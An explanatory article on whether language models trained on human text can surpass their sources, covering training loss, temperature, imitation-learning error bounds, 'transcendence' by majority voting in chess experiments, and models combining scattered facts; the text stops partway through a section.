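# Can AI models trained on human text discover new knowledge and correct human errors?

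## What does it mean for a model to go beyond human text?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The models learn these probabilities from enormous collections of books, web pages, scientific papers, forum posts and program code. People wrote most of this text, and it is incomplete and partly wrong. This raises the question of whether a system that learned to predict what people write can discover something no person knew, or correct something people got wrong. People who disagree about the answer often mean different things by going "beyond" human text, and telling these meanings apart requires a rough idea of how the training works.

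### Learning to predict and to imitate

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a large corpus. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model.

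At each position in a passage, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the preceding tokens. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Lambert (2025) gives the usual formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and training minimises the negative sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to that sum, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula does not measure truth, so if a passage in the corpus states a falsehood, a model that gives the falsehood a high probability has a lower sum on that passage.

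A base model does little besides continue text. Lambert gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida, and then produced a series of unrelated dates and calendar entries like those found on web pages.

The training distribution is how often each kind of text occurs in the training data. Recipes, for example, are much more common than treatises on Hittite law. A base model is in effect an estimate of this distribution.

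The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it chooses one, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. According to *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), the program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. Suppose the learned probabilities of three candidate tokens are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At temperature 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at 2 about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. Temperature changes how often the program picks the most probable token, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

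Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what demonstrators did, with no separate measure of whether it was right. Imitation learning has a long history in robotics. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a system learns from records of the situations a demonstrator faced and the actions they took. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that next-token prediction fits this description exactly, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Pretraining is an odd case of imitation because the demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the corpus, and they know different things and disagree with one another.

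### Learning from scores

The second stage of training is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and those that score well become more probable. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of a target. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Choices that earn points become more frequent, and after many rounds it learns, without any demonstration, to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm.

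When a language model learns by trial and error, each trial is normally a whole answer. The answer's score may come from a second model, trained on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It may also come from a checker, which is any procedure outside the model that tests an answer, such as running a program. Researchers call training with a checker reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

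*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes pretraining as maximising the probability of tokens that people have already written, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as maximising the expected score of answers that the model writes itself. Each question usually comes with a reference answer, so human knowledge can still enter training through the score, but the model generates the steps that lead to its answer. Developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model and commonly penalise the new model for drifting too far from it. A model trained in both stages has therefore learned from its own scored answers as well as from human text, so "trained on human text" only partly describes it.

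### Four claims that share a name

For a model, going beyond human text may mean doing better than each individual author. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that converses equally well about cryptography, international law and the novels of Dostoevsky, which few cryptographers could do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave that name to the case in which a model that learned to imitate a set of experts performs better than every one of them. Abreu and colleagues write the condition as R(model) > max R(expert), where R is the average score on a set of test questions under a given scoring rule, and the maximum runs over all the experts.

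Supporting this claim requires a scoring rule that does not simply defer to the experts, the same test for everyone, and a comparison with the best expert, since beating the average is much easier. The result also depends on the mix of questions. The cryptographer may well beat the chatbot on a test of cryptography alone, and the chatbot leads only when the test also covers law and literature. Even when the chatbot leads, every one of its answers could be something that somebody already knew.

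A different claim is that the model combines scattered facts into a conclusion nobody wrote down. Suppose a local history records that an engineer named Holt built a bridge, and a family memoir mentions that Holt was born in Leeds. No text gives the birthplace of the bridge's builder. A model that answers "Leeds" has joined facts from two authors, neither of whom could have given the answer alone.

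To show that a model combined two facts, a study has to establish that both facts were in the training data and that the conclusion was not, in any wording. This is difficult because, as *LUNA* (2023) notes, the training data of large models are often inaccessible or too large to search. One solution is to invent the facts. Abreu and colleagues took a large set of real relations between people, places and occupations and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that a model could not already have been trained on the conclusions. A single right answer is weak evidence in any case, because the model could have guessed it, as Leeds is a fair guess for a British engineer. Only a success rate over many such questions rules out guessing.

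Discovery is a stronger claim, because it means that the model reaches a true result no human knew. The web page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* offers a thought experiment. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars night after night without finding the law behind them. Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data that planets move in ellipses. Imagine a model whose training texts end in 1601 and whose task is to predict each figure in Brahe's journal. If the model computed the figures from the planet's true path, it would be using a regularity that Brahe did not know. If it could also state the law in a form that astronomers could test, it would have made a discovery in the full sense.

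An idea can be new to the individual who has it or new to human history, a distinction that *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) takes from Margaret Boden, a scholar of creativity. A pupil who works out Pythagoras' theorem unaided has an idea that is new only in the first sense. Discovery requires historical novelty, which is hard to establish for a model trained on a large part of the written record. *CreativeBench* (2026), a test of machine creativity, therefore measures how far a model's solution departs from the model's own default instead of measuring historical novelty.

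*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks possible evidence that a model has made a discovery. A current model stating Kepler's law is not evidence of discovery, because the law is in its training data. The same result from a model trained only on texts from before 1601 would be better evidence, although later knowledge can leak into such a corpus indirectly. The best evidence would be a model solving an open problem, with the question, the available information, the model's configuration and the human contributions recorded before anyone knows the result.

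Even then, truth and novelty have to be established separately. How to establish truth depends on the field. *NOVA* (2026) contrasts formal mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean can settle whether the stated theorem holds, with scientific hypotheses that may take years to test or need instruments that do not exist yet. A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every logical step follows. Lean will accept a correct proof of a theorem from 1890 just as it accepts one from this year, so establishing novelty requires searching papers, preprints, patents and databases.

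The border between combination and discovery is not sharp. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes that many discoveries join existing facts in a way that no one had recognised. Even a new theorem is, in a sense, already implied by published axioms. It differs from Holt's birthplace mostly in how much work it takes to get from the sources to the conclusion, and in whether anyone would learn something important from it.

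The remaining claim is that a model can correct human errors, which means contradicting most of its sources and being right. For example, *History and evolution of cytogenetics* recounts how Painter concluded in the early 1920s that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although he remarked in 1923 that he could count only 46 in his best cells. Forty or more later studies agreed on 48, and the error stood until 1956, when Tjio and Levan established the true number, 46. A model trained only on text up to 1955 would assign by far the highest probability to "48" when completing a sentence about the number of human chromosomes. It would be correcting its sources if it argued for 46 anyway, perhaps from Painter's remark about his best cells, whereas a model that answers "46" today is agreeing with its sources.

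Such a correction would also have been a discovery in 1955, but many corrections are not discoveries. If specialists know the truth but most web pages repeat a popular mistake, a model that gives the specialists' answer corrects most of its sources without adding to human knowledge.

To show that a model has corrected a human error, researchers must first count what the sources say, then support the right answer with evidence that does not come from those sources. They also need to record the model's failures. A system that disputes a hundred textbook statements and is right about two has shown little, unless something distinguished those two in advance. The wording of the question also matters, because a user who hints that the textbook is wrong gives away part of the answer.

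### What "outside the training distribution" can mean

People often reduce this question to whether a model can produce anything outside its training distribution, but that phrase has several conflicting technical meanings. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) counts an input as outside if its probability under the training distribution is exactly zero, as when every training text obeys a set of rules and the new one breaks a rule. *LUNA* describes a looser test, in which an input is outside if its estimated probability falls below a chosen threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a geometric definition, which treats examples as points in a space and counts a new point as outside if it lies beyond the smallest convex region containing all the training examples. The paper notes that for data with many independent dimensions, generalising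 at all requires going outside that region. By this definition, a model may leave its training data whenever it handles an ordinary new example.

Language models easily produce text that is absent from their training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that even the small models of its time almost always produced new text in sequences of more than six words. Words picked at random from a dictionary would also be new. Boden's criteria require a creative product to be surprising and valuable as well as new, and a discovery must also be true. Distance from the training data is a poor guide to any of these qualities. In 1955, "Human cells have 46 chromosomes" would have corrected the whole field, yet it differs by one digit from a sentence that textbooks of the time could have printed.

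A rare output is also different from an impossible one. The function that turns a model's scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. As *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains, every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability, including the proof of any theorem short enough to fit. This is a very weak claim, because a program that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would also eventually produce any given proof of 100 tokens, with a chance of about 1 in 10^470 per attempt.

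In practice, the number of attempts a correct answer takes is what matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1 per cent in a thousand attempts and about 63 per cent in a million. Failing to find the answer in a thousand samples therefore does not prove that the model cannot produce it. The sampling settings also matter. At temperature 0 each prompt has only one possible continuation, while at temperature 1 the same weights can produce any continuation. For this reason, Wu and colleagues define what a model can reach relative to a stated number of samples and sampling method.

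## Does learning from human text limit a model to human ability?

A language model can in principle produce any text, but training determines which texts become probable. The usual argument for a limit on models starts from this fact, and has three premises:

1. Pretraining improves a model only by raising the probability it gives to text that people wrote.
2. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce human text, with errors as frequent as they are in human writing.
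3. A model that reproduces human text has no knowledge or ability beyond that of the people who wrote it.

If all three are true, pretraining alone cannot take a model past human ability, however large the model or its corpus. The argument does not cover models also trained with reinforcement learning.

### What the training loss measures

The second premise follows from the mathematics of the loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start with the probabilities p with which human writers choose each possible next word in a given context. The model gives the same words probabilities q. Its expected loss, the cross-entropy, is the sum of two parts:

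Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The second term is the model's divergence from the writers, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p for every word. Training can change only q, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by matching human writers exactly.

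Training can push a model towards repeating a common error, as the chromosome count from the previous section shows. Suppose 95 per cent of the pre-1956 texts that state the number of human chromosomes give 48, and 5 per cent give the correct 46. A model that reproduces these proportions has an expected loss of 0.20 on that number (using natural logarithms), all of which is entropy. A model that assigns 90 per cent probability to 46 and 10 per cent to 48 has an expected loss of 2.19, about eleven times as much, so training would push it towards the first model.

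Real models come close to the minimum without reaching it. Arora and Goyal quote a formula that researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.86, which is 0.25 above the constant. Arora and Goyal interpret the constant as the entropy of language, assuming that a model would learn the human distribution perfectly if its size and training data kept growing. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found the same pattern, a constant plus a shrinking remainder, for images, video and mathematical problems. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) likewise treats successful training as reducing the divergence to zero, leaving only the entropy.

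None of this establishes the third premise. The mathematics describes the best possible output on human text, but not the abilities a system needs to produce it.

### Silver and Sutton's case against human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the best-known statement of the limit, reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human skills competently, but argue that it alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. One of their reasons is that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. Another is that existing data cannot capture new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond current human understanding. They also expect an "impenetrable ceiling" where people score a model's answers without seeing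 the consequences, because the model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

Silver and Sutton support this with a thought experiment. A system that learned to reason from human writing might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things 5,000 years ago, God 1,000 years ago, and Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that a system without such contact with the world would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

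The thought experiment is convincing when nobody had yet collected the evidence, since no library from 3000 BC contained the measurements behind quantum mechanics. It is weaker when the evidence had been recorded but nobody had drawn the conclusion, as with Brahe's journals before Kepler. Existing data can therefore contain the basis for a discovery that goes beyond what people currently understand. A shortage of good text would also slow progress, but it would not set a limit specifically at human level.

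Silver and Sutton's essay gives examples but no controlled comparison. Its main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof's results are evidence that learning from experience works, but they don't show how far learning from human data alone could have gone. Silver and Sutton's remedy is to take rewards from the world, but in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports the physicist Kyle Cranmer's objection that experiments on real systems take time and money, unlike moves in a game of Go.

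### How small errors accumulate

An older result is that an imitator may fall well short of the people it imitates. A learner trained on an expert's records sees only the situations the expert got into. For example, a careful driver's records contain few views from the edge of the road. If a car trained on them drifts slightly, it has little guidance and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

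J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

where J is the expected total cost over T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate e is the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. The bound assumes nothing about how the learner behaves anywhere else.

With an error rate of 0.001 on a task of 100 steps, the expected extra loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points if each error loses one point and has no further effect. If errors compound, the bound allows a loss of up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 points. Ross and colleagues also give an exact formula for a case in which the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With these numbers, it gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times as many as when errors stay isolated.

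The extra cost can be much lower when it is possible to recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that if an expert taking over after a wrong step could always keep the cost added by that step to at most u, the total extra cost is at most uTe, where e is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. With u = 3, the limit in the example is 0.3 instead of 10.

The bound limits how much worse than the expert a learner can be. It still holds if the learner does better, so it does not cap the learner at the expert's level.

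Later theory narrowed the conditions under which errors compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* studies learners that minimise the same logarithmic loss as pretraining and are flexible enough to represent the expert. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total accuracy grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older analysis. If the expert's choices vary, as writers' do, the number can still grow with T² unless mistakes are recoverable. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines learners too limited to represent what they imitate, such as a small model copying a powerful one. It proves that with any training objective that adds up losses token by token, the learner's error relative to the best available model can grow in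 proportion to the text's length.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun put the worry more simply for language models. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. At a 1 per cent error rate, a text of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors are not independent, that most tokens are easy to get right from nearby words, and that models often correct themselves later in a text. These objections are reasonable, although Arbuzov and colleagues have not fitted their replacement formula to data.

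*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models' errors build up over long tasks. The researchers gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as they received one word per turn. The best model in their main comparison, Qwen3-32B, made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but in fewer than 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

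Errors can still compound on harder tasks. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that leaving failed attempts in the context cut performance by 10 to 20 per cent. Later attempts tended to repeat the structure of the earlier mistakes, and neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check fully removed the effect. Compounding is therefore still a practical problem in long tasks, but its severity depends on the task and the training, and it doesn't limit a model to human ability.

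### A case of copied style without copied ability

In the early months of ChatGPT, several groups tried to reproduce it cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

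Tests with known answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 per cent to 15 per cent after broad training on ChatGPT output, while ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. More imitation data brought little or no improvement in coding, mathematics or general knowledge either. The style, however, transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also gave a list 13 per cent of the time, the imitator 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 per cent.

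Training the same model on about 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions raised its score from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The study therefore doesn't show that imitation copies only the surface, though it is sometimes cited as evidence for that. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the imitation models lacked knowledge that ChatGPT had picked up in pretraining, and that a dataset roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus could not supply it. The models probably learned ChatGPT's format first because it recurs in thousands of answers, whereas many facts appear once or not at all.

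Gudibande and colleagues also describe imitators as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy. Their experiments could not test this, because the broad imitators never came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The experiments most clearly showed that raters without expertise mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. Ratings from GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge, showed the same trends.

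### Predicting an author can take more than the author has

The main objection to the argument concerns its third premise. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The list's author multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model predicting the page from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to find the factors. Multiplying two primes is still easy when they are hundreds of digits long, but no known practical method can factor the product, so predicting such a list perfectly would require an ability its author didn't have.

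Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. The web also contains games between chess programs such as Stockfish, which play better than any person. A model that predicted their moves perfectly would have to play at their level, even though people posted the games. An author may also spend a day revising a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

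Once a reader has seen the product 8,633, its factors have zero entropy, because only one pair is possible. Any loss a model has on the factors is therefore divergence, which further training could in principle remove. The minimum possible loss is set by the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor, not by human skill, because people do not predict one another's writing perfectly.

This refutes the third premise as a general claim, since matching human text exactly would sometimes require more than human ability. It doesn't show that any actual model acquires such ability. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will not succeed at factoring large numbers. Lists of products and their factors make up a tiny part of the web, so failing on them adds almost nothing to a model's average loss. The model also does a fixed amount of computation per token, which makes the task hard and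 may make it impossible.

Yudkowsky wrote in his post that the training task is harder than being a human, and concluded that models would probably not think as humans do. One commenter objected that human tasks have no upper limit either, since a more intelligent person would also be better at achieving goals. Another noted that almost any task, including calculating digits of pi, leaves room for improvement beyond human level. The defensible claim is that the training objective still favours improvement after a model reaches human ability. How much a model then improves depends on the model, the data and the training method.

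*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, the web page behind the Brahe example, argues that nothing in theory prevents a model from surpassing its teachers, but similarly concedes that the language models of early 2025 did not seem to have reached that point yet. It mentions studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can predict positions well without using the underlying law, as astronomers before Kepler did with elaborate systems of circles, so a low loss on Brahe's journal would not by itself show which method the model was using.

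### Having an ability and showing it

A model that acquired greater than human ability might not use it when continuing human text. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can predict the mistakes a particular person will make. When she plays that person, she makes the same mistakes, although she may not be prone to them herself. He uses the comparison to argue against judging a model's ability by the errors it reproduces.

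Asking a model for better work does not necessarily produce it. Suppose a user gives a base model the heading "A complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis" and lets it continue. The Riemann hypothesis is a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and most texts with such a heading have contained flawed proofs. A model that predicts text very well would therefore probably write another flawed proof, even if it could find a correct one.

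Likewise, even if a model trained on text from before 1956 had worked out the true human chromosome count, it would still minimise its loss by giving 48 a probability of 95 per cent, and at temperature 0 it would always answer 48. Combining many writers' views can cancel out mistakes that differ between writers, but here nearly all the writers made the same mistake. To make 46 the usual answer, developers would need a further signal that favours the true number over the common one, such as a score based on a new count of the chromosomes.

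## How can an imitator outperform everyone it imitates?

A model trained only on text can do better than any of the writers it imitates if those writers make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues named this effect transcendence, worked out conditions for it, and tested them by training models on the games of weak chess players. Training on text alone does little, however, to correct a mistake that nearly every writer makes.

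### Why exact imitation gives an average score

The theory starts with a simple case in which several experts answer questions from the same list, and each training example pairs a question with the answer of one expert, picked at random. If the training data are unlimited and the model can match any pattern in them, minimising the loss teaches the model to give each answer the average of the experts' probabilities. For example, with two experts, if one answers "yes" to a question 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent of the time, the model answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time.

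A model that samples from these probabilities at temperature 1 gets the average of the experts' scores. With k experts,

R(model) = (1/k) × [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] ≤ max R(expert)

This model's score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot be higher than the best expert's. If two experts score 50 and 70 per cent on a test, the model scores 60.

### How a low temperature acts as a vote

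At temperature 0, the program always gives the answer with the highest learned probability. An answer's learned probability is its share of the experts' answers, so the program gives the experts' most common answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when this answer scores better on average over the test than the best expert.

Suppose that five people each answer 60 per cent of a long list of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. A model trained on all their answers is right 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it is right whenever at least three of the five people were right, which has a probability of

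10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five people are right. With 101 people instead of five, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time with five people and about 2 per cent with 101. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model worse when most people are wrong.

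Independence matters just as much. Suppose each of the 101 people is still right 60 per cent of the time, but they all share the same misconception on 30 per cent of the questions. Each person must then be right about 86 per cent of the time on the rest. The vote is wrong on every question affected by the misconception and right on almost all the others, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time overall. Adding more people with the same misconception doesn't help. The human chromosome count before 1956 was a question of this kind.

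When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most experts get it wrong. Abreu and colleagues, who call this route "skill denoising", simulated experts who each had the right answer for only 20 per cent of the facts in a fictional world. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts was right more than 80 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' level at temperature 1. On average, 20 experts give the right answer to a question, while the other 80 are split among the wrong ones. If 50 wrong answers are equally common, each comes from fewer than two experts.

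Zhang and colleagues prove two special cases. In one, a single expert usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. The random picks are spread over all the possible answers, so the best answer remains the most common, and sampling from the model at a low temperature removes the mistakes. A model can thus outperform even one person by always giving that person's usual answer.

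In the other case, each expert is perfect in one field and guesses at random everywhere else. With five experts in five fields and ten possible answers per question, a model that imitates them all gives the right answer with a probability of 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/10 = 28 per cent, and each wrong answer with a probability of 8 per cent. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely answer, so it is right every time, while each expert scores only 28 per cent on a test that covers the fields equally. The model can outperform every expert only if the test includes at least two of the fields, because in a single field one expert is already perfect.

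These theorems treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model picks one token at a time. Suppose 60 per cent of writers give the right answer, split equally between three wordings that start with different words, and the other 40 per cent give a wrong answer in identical words. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable first word, which is that of the wrong answer, at 40 per cent against 20 per cent for each of the others. Chess is better suited to testing the theory because its standard notation gives writers one way to write each move.

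### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues took their training data from about a billion human games played on the chess website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models, each on games by players rated up to a different cap: 1000, 1300 or 1500. Higher ratings mean stronger players, and an average player is rated about 1500. The models were small, with 50 million weights each, and learned to predict the next character in written records of the moves. They received no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings.

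Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks the most probable character, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to take about 93 per cent of the points. The model capped at 1300 also reached about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The researchers tried temperatures up to 1.5, and models beat their caps only at low temperatures.

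They also used Stockfish to evaluate the moves of the model capped at 1000:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose the best move | Chose one of the five best moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.001 improved the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. This fits the voting explanation, since weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

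To explain why the third model failed to improve on its sources, the researchers measured how much players varied in their choice of move. For a given position with n legal moves, they calculated

variety = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of players who chose each move. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. If players split evenly between two of four legal moves, it is 0.5. Averaged over roughly 3,000 common positions per dataset, variety was highest with the cap at 1000 and lowest with the cap at 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, the stronger players share more of their mistakes, and a vote can't remove them.

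The chess results do not establish this explanation. The measure leaves out most positions from the middle of a game because they occur only once, and the researchers did not vary the variety of moves separately from the players' skill. All three models also ended up near 1500, which may be about the limit for models of this size that play without seeing the board. A simpler classification task gives better support, because the researchers could control the experts' errors directly and transcendence required both varied experts and a low temperature. The basic effect also appeared in Maia 1, the earlier model that gave Zhang and colleagues the idea for their study. Maia 1 had a different design and played at about 1500 after training on players rated 1100 to 1200.

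### When people write about what they know

The theory above assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. But entomologists write more about insects than other people do. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Cunningham (2023) argues that this is why language models answer so many questions well. A model that predicts typical text about insects writes roughly what an entomologist would. For the same reason, he expects it to answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

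This route, which Abreu and colleagues call "skill selection", works even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about cryptography 10 per cent of the time, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. Each scores 50 per cent on a test that covers both subjects equally. If each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from the combined text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, the model is right only 50 per cent of the time.

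Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts a and b, transcendence by ordinary sampling requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the probability that the text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

They tested the effect by dividing the facts of their fictional world into 5,000 areas. Each simulated expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts and was more likely to write about areas they knew well. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy. The more the experts wrote outside their areas, the less accurate the models were.

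The simulation assumed that people write about the subjects they know, which may not be true of real text. Cunningham says the people who write most about conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and partisan politics may be the least accurate. He also points out that developers often train models on answers by paid writers who are not specialists, which could make the models worse at specialist questions.

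### Conclusions that no writer could reach alone

Voting and selection both favour answers that somebody in the training data already had. Cunningham's model also allows for "interpolation", in which a computer combines different people's observations to answer a question that none of them could. He represents an answer as a sum of separate effects, as in the following example:

- Farmer A harvested 13 sacks from a field with fertiliser and irrigation, and 9 from one with irrigation only.
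- Farmer B also harvested 13 sacks with both, and 11 with fertiliser only.

Neither farmer knows what a field with neither treatment would yield. From both sets of records, a model can work out that going without fertiliser lowers the yield by 4 sacks and going without irrigation lowers it by 2, so it can estimate a yield of 13 − 4 − 2 = 7 sacks. This is right only if the two effects add together. If fertiliser has no effect on unirrigated land, the true answer is 11. The model can also do worse than farmer A if the records contain errors. For example, if farmer B had also published a guess of 5 sacks for a field with irrigation only, the model might give an answer between 5 and the correct 9.

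Abreu and colleagues tested a version of this with questions such as where the engineer who built a bridge was born. They trained a model with a billion weights on single facts from many experts, plus 80,000 examples of combined facts in which one expert knew both parts. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. When a question required facts from two different experts, it was right 34 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording in the training text raised this to 37 per cent. Accuracy rose above 60 per cent when the model could write down the connecting fact before answering. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in joining the facts without an intermediate step.

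In those questions, the training text stated both facts the model had to combine. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact from evidence that never stated it. They gave five real cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between a renamed city and a known one. One distance only places a city on a circle around the known city, so the model had to combine several statements to identify it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer.

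When Treutlein and colleagues asked the trained models which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, without any of the distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The models could also use what they had inferred about the city. Given a choice between a typical food of the city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned 57 per cent probability to the right one.

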